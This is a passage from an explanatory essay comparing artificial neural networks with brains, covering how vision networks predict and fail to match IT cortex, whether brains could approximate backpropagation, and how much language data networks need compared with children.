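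Psychologists deal with this by changing one thing at a time. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly called it a cat, while standard networks mostly classified it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues say that networks fail to reproduce many such findings about human vision, and that researchers should judge models by these experiments rather than by how much variance the models explain.

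Several leading modellers, including DiCarlo, Yamins and Schrimpf, replied in *Let's move forward* (2023). They objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no alternative model that could take in a picture and make predictions about it. They also saw no conflict between benchmarks and experiments, because researchers can add the results of controlled experiments to a public benchmark and test every model on them. This answers the charge that the approach can't accommodate experiments, but the lack of an alternative doesn't make a model that fails those experiments any more accurate.

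Experiments that use networks to control brain activity offer a stronger reply. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design artificial images meant to make particular sites in monkeys' V4 fire as strongly as possible. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks*, a review, reports that the resulting firing rate was 39% above the highest rate for natural images. Guo and colleagues cite similar work by Tuckute and colleagues, who used a language model to produce sentences that drive or suppress activity in the human language network. A network that predicted firing only by exploiting coincidences in natural images should fail on images this unnatural. Success with them is good evidence that the network has captured what the neurons respond to, though it doesn't show how the brain computes the response.

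### Better recognition, worse prediction

Doerig and colleagues noted that newer vision networks no longer predict the brain better when they recognise objects better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, predicted IT neurons less well. Recordings that showed which parts of a picture drove the neurons suggested that the networks had come to rely on different visual features from those IT encodes, and that this discrepancy grew as accuracy improved.

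Linsley and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for relying on parts of a picture that people do not rely on. These networks could improve in accuracy without becoming worse models of IT, so the fault lay in the training objective and data, not in the use of artificial units. But the penalty requires information about people that ordinary engineering does not use, so researchers who want better models of the brain can't just wait for more capable AI.

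### Predicting the network from the brain

All the vision scores so far measure how well the network predicts brain activity. Muzellec and Kar, at York University in Toronto, asked whether brain activity can also predict the network's activity. Their study appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

The direction of prediction matters. Suppose a monkey's neurons respond to an object's shape and size, while a network's units respond to shape, size and background texture. A weighted sum of the units can predict every neuron perfectly by giving the texture units a weight of zero, but no weighted sum of the neurons can predict the texture units. The network would get a perfect score on the usual test, which predicts neurons from units, and only predicting units from neurons would reveal the difference.

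The researchers recorded from macaque IT cortex. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds, and 300 more of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. They fitted linear maps from network units to neurons, which is the usual direction, and then from neurons to each network unit.

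The two directions gave very different results. Models that explained about half the variance in the neurons' activity often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar ran the same test between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

The comparison between monkeys is the most important part of the study because it tests whether limited sampling could explain the missing features. Electrodes record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, so a feature that seems to be missing from the brain might exist in unrecorded neurons. If IT had many such features, one monkey's recorded neurons should often fail to predict the other's too, since both sets of recordings are equally limited.

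In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar call the network units that IT can predict "common" and those it cannot "unique". The best-predicted units were better predictors of how well people and macaques would tell objects apart than the worst-predicted units were. In the university's announcement, Kar interprets the results to mean that networks solve visual tasks "partly using internal strategies that the brain may not use." The size of the mismatch varied with the number of dimensions in the network's activity, the training objective and how well the network resisted small alterations designed to fool it.

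Raugel and colleagues also used brain activity to predict network activity in their work on language, but they first reduced each layer to its 50 strongest patterns of activity. Their method was therefore unlikely to find the kind of unit that Muzellec and Kar call unique.

Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry. They worked with one type of vision network, which trains without labels by learning to treat two altered copies of a picture as the same. During training, they controlled how the network's activity was spread over its dimensions. If the dimensions are ranked by how much of the variance each accounts for, the share of dimension number i roughly follows

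share ∝ 1 ÷ iᵅ

When α is 1, the tenth dimension has a tenth of the variance of the first. A larger α concentrates more of the activity in the first few dimensions. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value, without training on brain data.

With the largest values of α, the share of variance in the network that the brain could explain rose from 12% to 29%. They also calculated a combined score that is low if either direction is poor:

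combined score = 2 × forward × reverse ÷ (forward + reverse)

The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in ordinary, forward prediction as modest, but their averages suggest it was larger. A combined score of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33%, whereas the figures from before the change imply one of roughly 50% or more.

So neural networks need not have this asymmetry. But the reverse score may have improved partly because the network became simpler. Activity with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from 168 recording sites, even if the remaining dimensions are no more like a brain's. Muzellec and Kar's result is stronger evidence against current vision networks than the differences in wiring are, because it concerns the activity on which defenders base their case.

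### From prediction to explanation

The networks discussed so far learned a task such as recognising objects or predicting words, and their match with the brain was a by-product. Several teams now train large networks directly on brain recordings. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents one such model, which predicts how the human brain responds to complex stimuli. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that well-funded teams, including ones at Stanford University and Neuralink, are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. A good prediction from such a model is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than one from a network that wasn't trained on brain data, because the model was trained to make that prediction.

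In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body.

The pessimistic answer to the first question is that a network with billions of parameters only replaces one mystery with another. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, an essay in The Transmitter, warns of "prediction without compression", in which scientists could end up unable to understand either the brain or the model. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, raises the same problem of explaining one black box with another in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026). *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter,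 compares these models with Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms and legs. It is uncertain whether anyone will be able to extract an equally short account of behaviour from a foundation model.

Optimists argue that an accurate model is a good place to start, because researchers can change any unit, run the same input again and see what happens. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) proposes perturbing AI models in the hope of learning something more general, much as biologists do with flies or mice. It also describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers adjust a pretrained language model to bring its activity closer to recordings of human brain activity.

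*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) gives one encouraging example of a predictive model that later helped with explanation. It describes a large network that predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V4. The researchers compressed this network drastically while keeping comparable accuracy, which made it small enough for them to investigate how it worked. The compact model is still only a hypothesis about V4, and experiments on the neurons have to test it.

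Most of these recordings leave out the role of the body. The monkeys looked at pictures on a screen and the people lay or sat still, whereas an animal that moves around changes what it sees with every step. A model fitted to such recordings could predict them perfectly and still miss how seeing and moving depend on each other. Adding a body doesn't guarantee a better explanation, however, as Tuthill and colleagues showed with a walking fly that had a worm's connectome.

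## How connections change: backpropagation and synaptic plasticity

Whether a network is a good model of learning depends on how its weights change. Worden blames the slow learning of large networks on the Hebbian rule, but engineers train them with backpropagation, which uses information that the Hebbian rule leaves out.

### The Hebbian rule and the error-driven rule

In the simplest form of the Hebbian rule, the change in a weight depends only on the activity of the two neurons it connects:

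Δw = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of each step. The error-driven rule for an output unit looks similar:

Δw = η × x × (t − y)

The new symbol, t, is the target, meaning the right answer.

Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs. It has two inputs, each with an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.4, so its output is 0.8. The target is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The Hebbian rule raises each weight by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the next output is 0.96. The error-driven rule changes each weight by 0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08, and the next output is 0.64. If the inputs stay the same, the output grows by a fifth each time under the Hebbian rule, without limit, so modellers usually add a constraint on the weights. Under the error-driven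 rule, the output shrinks by a fifth each time, towards the target.

This difference undermines Worden's explanation of slow learning. He argues that a Hebbian synapse learns from every pulse that reaches it and therefore can't concentrate on the variables that matter. A bee might find nectar in a blue flower with round leaves and then none in a red flower with round leaves. If a unit had learned to predict nectar partly from the leaves, it would wrongly predict nectar in the red flower, and the error-driven rule would weaken the connection from "round leaves". The Hebbian rule would strengthen it, because the leaf input and the output were both active. Error-driven training sorts relevant variables from irrelevant ones, though it may need many examples.

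Brains show Hebbian changes. In many experiments, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few thousandths of a second before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Unlike backpropagation as engineers run it, the Hebbian rule is local, meaning that it uses only signals available at the synapse itself.

### Backpropagation in a small network

Backpropagation solves the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to a mistake. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) introduces this problem with the example of a child who misreads a letter aloud. The fault may lie in synapses in visual areas, speech areas or somewhere in between.

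A network with one input x, two middle units and one output is enough to show how it does this. The weights u₁ and u₂ lead from the input to the middle units, and w₁ and w₂ lead from the middle units to the output. Leaving out the nonlinear function for the moment,

h₁ = u₁x, h₂ = u₂x, y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the middle units. Training aims to reduce the squared error, E = ½(t − y)². For each weight, calculus gives the slope of E, which is how quickly E rises as that weight increases. A small increase in w₁ raises y by h₁ times as much, so the slope for w₁ is −(t − y)h₁. A small increase in u₁ first raises h₁ by x times as much, and this raises y by w₁x times as much. The slope for u₁ is therefore −(t − y)w₁x. Moving each weight a small step against its slope gives the two rules:

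Δw₁ = η(t − y)h₁

Δu₁ = η(t − y)w₁x

The rules for w₂ and u₂ have the same form. If the middle units apply a nonlinear function, the rule for u₁ also includes the slope of that function. The quantity (t − y)w₁ is the middle unit's error term. In a deeper network, the program finds a unit's error term by adding up the error terms of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. The program works back this way, layer by layer, to the input.

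If x is 1, both u's are 0.5, w₁ is 1.2 and w₂ is −0.4, the output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the target is 1, the error is 0.6, and the error terms of the middle units are 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, u₁ rises to 0.572 and u₂ falls to 0.476. After the w's have changed too, the output is about 0.53.

The two middle units had the same input and the same activity, so the Hebbian rule would have changed u₁ and u₂ equally. Backpropagation changed them in opposite directions because one unit excites the output and the other inhibits it, a difference that is not detectable at the synapses being changed.

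### What a brain would need

The rule for u₁ contains w₁. A computer can look up w₁, but in a brain u₁ would be the strength of a synapse on the middle neuron's dendrites, and w₁ the strength of a synapse at the far end of its axon. Stephen Grossberg described this difficulty in 1987 and called it the weight transport problem. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that backpropagation, taken at face value, needs information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of its synapses. Chemicals do travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016).

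A second set of connections could carry the errors back, but each would need the same strength as the matching forward connection. Whittington and Bogacz report that two-way connections are significantly more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but not always present. Lin and colleagues found that only about 14% of connections in the fly have a direct connection running the other way. Even where both connections exist, something must keep their strengths equal.

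The brain would also have to send error signals separately from ordinary activity, and with the right sign. One middle neuron in the example needs an error signal of 0.72 and the other −0.24, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. If the feedback excited or inhibited the neurons, it would also change h₁ and h₂, which the network needs to compute its output and to change the w's.

Timing is a further problem. A training program computes the output, stores every unit's activity, computes the errors and only then changes the weights. But an animal keeps receiving new sensory input while its brain works out corrections.

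Whittington and Bogacz add that real neurons fire all-or-none spikes. Backpropagation needs the slope of a unit's response, and a response that jumps from nothing to a full spike has no useful slope.

The simplest way around these problems would be to broadcast one signal to every neuron, for instance by releasing dopamine after a success. Each synapse could then strengthen or weaken according to whether its recent activity was followed by good results. This kind of learning works, but it becomes very slow in large networks, because when a thousand neurons vary at once, the effect of any one on the result is hard to detect among the effects of the others.

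### Feedback through random connections

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback connections don't need to copy the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces w₁ in the rule for u₁ with a fixed random number, b₁:

Δu₁ = η(t − y)b₁x

This can still work when b₁ has the wrong sign and at first pushes u₁ the wrong way, because w₁ also changes during training and drifts towards b₁. Each correction to u₁ adds something proportional to (t − y)b₁ to the middle unit's activity h₁. The next correction to w₁ multiplies h₁ by the error. If the error still has the same sign, the product of the two errors is positive, so the amount this adds to w₁ has the sign of b₁. The forward weights thus come to resemble the feedback weights, although no information about strengths passes between them.

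The researchers measured this by treating the corrections for all the middle units together as a direction in space. At the start, the direction from random feedback was about 90 degrees from that of backpropagation, so it did not help. The angle then shrank quickly, though never to zero. Any angle below 90 degrees is enough for small steps to reduce the error.

On a standard handwritten-digit test, networks trained by backpropagation misread 2.4% of new examples, and networks trained with random feedback misread 2.1%. Lillicrap and colleagues also removed half of the forward and feedback connections at random, so that two neurons had a 25% chance of being connected both ways. The error rate was then 2.4%, the same as with backpropagation. A larger network reached 1.8% with its forward and feedback signals running at the same time. It had three middle layers of 1,500 units, which fired at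 random with a probability that depended on their input.

However, these networks were shallow, and *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) observes that the method gets worse as networks get deeper. The paper also discusses an older idea from David Zipser and Rumelhart, in which the forward and feedback connections change by the same amount at every step. If the connections start equal, this reproduces backpropagation exactly, but it also brings back the perfect symmetry that critics had found implausible.

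### Errors as differences in activity

Random feedback removes the need for matching weights but doesn't explain how neurons represent errors. In 2020 Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues suggested in *Backpropagation and the brain* that feedback changes the activity of neurons in earlier layers, and that this change represents the error. An increase in activity represents a positive error and a decrease a negative one, so neurons don't need negative firing rates.

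For an output unit, the arithmetic is simple. The error-driven rule can be split in two:

ηx(t − y) = ηxt − ηxy

The first part is the Hebbian rule applied while the output has its target value, and the second is the same rule in reverse, applied while the output has its predicted value. A network could therefore weaken connections while it makes a prediction and strengthen them once it receives the target. Whittington and Bogacz describe models in which feedback connections spread the target to earlier layers, so that these layers can learn in the same way.

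The synapses in such a network need a signal that indicates whether the network is in its prediction phase or its correction phase, and nobody knows whether brains have one. Rhythms in brain activity might provide this signal, with prediction in one part of each cycle and correction in another. In a later version of the model, the output moves gradually from its predicted value to the target at a speed proportional to the error, so each synapse can learn from how fast the receiving neuron's activity is changing. But this version still needs a signal to stop learning when no target is present.

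Dendrites offer a way to keep feedback apart from ordinary input. A pyramidal neuron has basal dendrites near its cell body and apical dendrites that reach towards the surface of the brain, where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) describes a network whose neurons keep the two kinds of input in separate compartments. With one middle layer, the network's corrections approximated those of backpropagation. But *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) points out that the idea of errors forming on dendrites has been little tested as a model of the whole cortex. Sacramento and colleagues used dendritic errors to train a network of three areas to recognise digits, but the method has not been shown to scale to many areas.

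### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

Predictive coding gives errors neurons of their own. In this theory, some neurons represent a value, such as the presence of an edge in a picture, and others represent the difference between that value and what neighbouring layers predict. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, describe a version in which each layer predicts the next one. For a single connection of weight v, leaving out the nonlinear function,

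error = z − vx

Δv = η × error × x

where x is the value in one layer and z the value in the next. The change depends only on the activity of an error neuron and a value neuron, so the rule is local. Oliviers and colleagues call it Hebbian, because it multiplies the activities of two connected neurons. This complicates the correction to Worden a little. A rule can have a Hebbian form and still correct errors if one of the two neurons represents an error, but the training programs for large language models contain no such neurons.

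Predictive coding doesn't remove the matching problem by itself, because error neurons have to influence value neurons through connections that correspond to v. In the model in the 2026 paper on error neurons, a shift in an error neuron's baseline can also turn a positive error into a negative one, so learning tolerates variation among the neurons that represent values but not among those that represent errors. Experimenters could test this by adding the same noise to neurons in different layers of the cortex. If the model is right, noise in layers 2 and 3, where it places the error neurons, should disrupt learning much more than noise in layer 5.

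In predictive coding, the neurons' activity settles before any weights change, and this can alter what the network learns. Song and colleagues (2024) call this principle prospective configuration in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation*. The network first finds the activity that would fit the right answer, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely.

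In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. It should lower its expectation of the sound and keep its expectation of the smell.

A small calculation shows how the two methods differ. In this example, "river" excites one middle unit, which excites "sound" and "smell", and every activity and weight equals 1. The new target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation weakens both the connection from the middle unit to "sound" and the connection from "river" to the middle unit, because that unit contributed to the error. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers the expected sound to 0.64 and the expected smell to 0.8, even though the bear had predicted the smell correctly.

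In prospective configuration, the outputs take their target values and the middle unit settles at an activity of 2/3, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. At that activity, "smell" is higher than predicted and "sound" is lower, so the connection to "smell" strengthens and the other two weaken. When the learning rate is large enough to bring the expected sound down to 0.65, the expected smell is still 0.93. The expected smell falls much less than it does under backpropagation, for about the same progress on the sound. Learning this way should therefore interfere less with what the learner already knows. Experimenters can look for this difference, since the two methods should produce different side effects from the same experience.

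### Performance on larger tasks

Most of these methods have been shown to work only in small networks. Oliviers and colleagues used networks with two middle layers of 256 neurons for simple black-and-white pictures, and small convolutional networks for colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Their version of predictive coding classified the pictures about as accurately as backpropagation did. It did slightly worse when the networks had to learn compressed descriptions of colour pictures without labels, and they think this may be because it uses only local signals. It also needed 32 rounds of settling before each change of weights, whereas a standard network needs one pass forwards and one back.

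Results on the much harder ImageNet test depend on how the network sends errors backward. Bartunov and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, found that random feedback and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation. Akrout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, nearly matched backpropagation by letting the feedback connections learn too, using locally available signals. Grossberg and Crick objected that backpropagation needs matching weights, and this now looks like the easiest objection to answer.

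Leading laboratories still train large language models by backpropagation, and the models' attention layers make this process even less like anything known in a brain. If a model predicts the thousandth word wrongly, part of the error flows back to its processing of the first word. The training program can use that error because it has stored the model's activity for every word. To learn this way, a brain would have to preserve its activity from minutes earlier or have some other way of working out which earlier activity contributed to the error. Experiments with pictures don't test this, because the network has the whole picture before it begins to learn from it.

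### Plasticity in living animals

Showing that a brain could approximate backpropagation does not show that any brain does. Changes in the strength of synapses are called synaptic plasticity, and experimenters can now follow some of them while an animal learns.

One of the clearest examples comes from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In experiments published in 2017, neuroscientists recorded from silent neurons in the hippocampus of mice running on a treadmill. When a neuron's dendrites produced a plateau potential, a large and unusually long rise in voltage, the neuron often became a place cell for the part of the track where the mouse was at the time, sometimes after a single plateau. The researchers triggered most of the plateaus by injecting current, but some arose naturally.

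The synapses that grew stronger were active up to several seconds before or after the plateau, and some had played no part in making the neuron fire. This time window was about a hundred times longer than in the usual Hebbian experiments. Consistent with the longer window, mice that ran faster got larger new place fields (the stretch of track where the neuron responds), because they covered more ground during those seconds. Running speed should hardly affect the size of the field if synapses change only when they are active within a few hundredths of a second of the plateau.

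The researchers then reproduced the effect in slices of brain tissue. When input and a plateau coincided, pairing them five times roughly tripled the strength of the synapses. The synapses still strengthened somewhat when the input came more than three seconds before the plateau. They named the process behavioural time scale synaptic plasticity.

Later experiments showed that it can also weaken synapses and revise what a neuron has learned. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025) explains that a second plateau close to the first place field moves the field to the new location, while one farther away adds another field without moving the first. The mechanism is still unclear. One proposal is that each active synapse keeps a chemical trace for a few seconds, and a plateau strengthens the synapses that still have one. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity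 rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) contrasts these rapid changes with Hebbian ones, which depend on repeated, simultaneous activity on both sides of a synapse.

This differs from the Hebbian rule and isn't much like the training of a language model. As in error-driven learning, a separate signal determines when learning happens, and the 2017 team speculated that new events, rewards and punishments may make plateaus more likely. But a plateau doesn't obviously represent the difference between an output and a target, and it produces one large change rather than the many small ones that backpropagation makes.

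A single neuron can follow more than one learning rule. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama trained mice for two weeks to press a lever when they heard a tone, and watched individual synapses in the motor cortex. They used one sensor to detect the chemical arriving at each synapse and another to detect the receiving neuron's activity (Dolan 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). On basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen when they were active while the neuron fired, as Hebb proposed. On apical dendrites, they strengthened when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses.

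The researchers then prevented some of the neurons from firing. The basal synapses no longer strengthened with training, but the apical ones still did. This is stronger evidence than the original correlations because it shows that only the basal synapses' rule depends on the neuron's firing. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* notes that artificial networks typically use the same set of rules throughout. The experiment covered one type of neuron in one region, so other neurons may behave differently.

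### Evidence of neuron-specific errors

Neither of these experiments showed whether the cortex sends different neurons different corrections, as backpropagation requires. Earlier evidence was indirect. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) reports that the changing activity of neurons in the visual pathway fits models whose neurons signal errors as well as features. But models that computed different kinds of error fitted about equally well, so the recordings could not show what the errors were for or whether they drove learning.

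Mark Harnett, Valerio Francioni and their colleagues at MIT published a more direct test in *Nature* in February 2026. Usually, nobody knows how a given neuron contributes to an animal's behaviour, and therefore which correction it should receive. The MIT team solved this by choosing how each neuron would contribute. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. The mouse earned a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

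Like the two middle units in the earlier example, one group of neurons excites the output and the other inhibits it. A signal broadcast to the whole brain would be the same for both groups, but backpropagation requires opposite signals. The researchers found opposite signals at the neurons' dendrites, and when they suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals tailored to individual neurons.

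The result is strong evidence against the old claim that brains can't deliver signed, neuron-specific errors, but weaker evidence for backpropagation as a whole. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment doesn't show that errors pass back through several layers of cortex. It also doesn't show whether each signal matches the neuron's contribution in size, as the formula requires, or only in sign. Experimenters could test this by giving some neurons a larger effect on the display than others, or by reversing a neuron's effect halfway through training to see whether the signal at its dendrites also reverses.

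The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, may deliver specific teaching signals by a different route. Each of its Purkinje cells normally receives a single climbing fibre, and Marr proposed in 1969 that signals from these fibres trigger learning in the cells. *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo* (2025) reports that researchers working with awake mice activated a Purkinje cell's ordinary inputs with light and its climbing fibre with a touch or other sensation. Pairing the two produced lasting changes in the cell's inhibitory responses. If Marr was right, a Purkinje cell can learn from a signal carried by its own climbing fibre, without any error passing backwards through layers.

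### Reaching a solution and learning it

A network trained with a biologically unrealistic rule can still reach the same solution as a brain. In the digit-recognition experiments by Lillicrap and colleagues, networks trained with random feedback developed much the same feature detectors as networks trained by backpropagation. When the task and the data largely determine which features are useful, the training rule may make little difference to what the network learns.

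But an unrealistic rule cannot also model how the brain found that solution, because the rule determines how much a learner gains from one event, what it unlearns along the way and what it gets wrong before it succeeds. The bear calculation shows that two learners with the same starting weights and the same experience can end up with different expectations about salmon if they use different rules.

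Defenders sometimes reply that backpropagation is an idealisation and that brains only have to approximate it. In its weakest form, this claim is almost uninformative, because any learner that reduces its error through small enough changes to its weights must move them within 90 degrees of the direction backpropagation would choose, however it arrives at those changes. The claim is informative only if it specifies something about the mechanism, for example that the signal at a neuron's dendrites depends on how strongly the neuron affects the output.

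Critics could argue in 1989 that the brain had no way of running anything like backpropagation, but that argument has largely failed. Their better argument now is that the learning rules found in living animals are more varied than the single procedure used to train a language model, and that at least one of them can store a place after a single visit. Even a brain that followed backpropagation exactly would not have to learn as slowly as a language model, because the number of examples a learner needs also depends on its initial wiring and what it has already learned.

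## How much language data networks and children need

Language is the easiest place to test premise 3, that large networks need more examples than any animal meets in a lifetime, because researchers can count words. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, give the two figures that people usually compare. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

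15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

Trhlik and colleagues call this a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but their own figures give more than five. A child would have to hear over 36,000 tokens every second, day and night, to reach 15 trillion in 13 years.

### What the ratio compares

Estimates for children vary widely. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper limit at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Children who grow up with little talk around them may hear a tenth of that, and they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. By age 20, estimates range from about 30 million words to 400 million, and the higher figure includes years of heavy reading. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an assumption of 2 to 7 million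 words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. The usual figure of 100 million therefore gives networks more words than children get by that age.

The leading laboratories rarely publish how much text they use. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) say that current models train on more than 10 trillion words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the most advanced models. Ten trillion is 25,000 times the highest figure for a 20-year-old, and 100 trillion is over 3 million times the lowest.

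These ratios compare a network's tokens with a child's words, and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often splits one word into several tokens. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) get about 13 million tokens from 10 million words. The tokenizer in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) produces 19.5 million from the same number of words. At those rates, a child's 100 million words would be 130 to 195 million tokens, which lowers the ratio for Llama 3 to between 77,000 and 115,000.

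Repetition is a bigger complication. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times has read only one article but has been exposed to ten thousand words. Counts of what children hear measure exposure, so a lullaby sung every night is counted every night. A small network that goes through 100 million words ten times has been exposed to a billion words, ten times as many as the child.

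A leading language model also learns much that a 13-year-old doesn't. It works in dozens of languages rather than one or two, writes software, and answers questions about tax law and organic chemistry. Much of its training text goes towards this breadth of knowledge, which no person has. Fluency alone may need far less text. For example, the match between language models and brain recordings was close to its maximum after the models had trained on about 100 million words.

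Patel replies that adding a single skill still takes a lot of data after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem, while a student would try it once or twice. This is a good point about current practice, but the companies want reliable products and can afford the data, so the amount they use is only an upper limit on what a pretrained model needs.

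### Networks trained on a child's share of words

A better test is to give a network only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, has asked researchers to do this since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small" (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The organisers supply speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may use other text within the limit.

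The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) treats a score near 90% as human-level.

The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 80% with 10 million words and 85% with 100 million. Each of its layers can draw on a mixture of all the earlier layers, not just the one before it. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, reached 86% with 100 million words. It learns two tasks at once, predicting the next word and filling in words hidden anywhere in the sentence. Many entrants tried a "curriculum" that moves from easy to harder text, but it seldom helped much. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes one exception, in which the training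 program hid nouns and verbs first and other kinds of word later.

So networks can get close to people on this test with about as many words as a child hears, but only under rather favourable conditions. In the first two rounds, entrants could go through the data as often as they liked, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong link between the amount of computation and the score. Choshen and colleagues consider it implausible that a child hears everything hundreds of times, so from 2025 the organisers capped exposure at ten times the word limit, which usually means ten passes. The two models that won awards for language tasks that year scored 71% with 10 million words and 77% with 100 million. These scores are lower than those of earlier winners, but the cap may not be the whole reason, because the models differ in other ways too.

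The winning models also didn't learn mainly from the kind of language children hear. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, and the 100-million-word limit does not count the text that model learned from. The choice of text seems to matter little. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which one network scored 61% on BLiMP whether it trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from realistic input. That inference is uncertain because nobody can test whether a child would learn equally well from Wikipedia.

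The models' other language abilities are further from human level than their grammar. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, but that all fell short of both Llama and people on a set of comprehension tasks. In the Strict track, none of the new entries beat the organisers' own version of GPT-BERT overall. The models also failed to develop robust in-context learning, so the organisers had to train them further on each comprehension task before testing them. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can follow the instructions for a new game after hearing far less language than that.

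The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, from a model in the Strict track. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that on the Strict-Small leaderboard in July, a model with 12 million parameters scored 71%, almost the same as a version of GPT-BERT with 31 million. Models are still weak on knowledge of the everyday world. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the highest score in the Strict track on a test of this knowledge was 59.5%, and guessing gives 50%.

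The competition also tests whether models learn words in the same order as children. The organisers' GPT-2 model tended to learn them in the opposite order, and one of the Relational Attention models showed no reliable relationship. The order in which models learn words may matter more than their grammar scores for a claim about how children learn.

### Models trained on the experience of one child

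BabyLM models learn from text collected from many sources, but in a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues at New York University used recordings of one child's experience. The child, called Sam, wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of six and 25 months, according to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*. The researchers used 61 hours of the footage, roughly 1% of the time a child is awake over those months.

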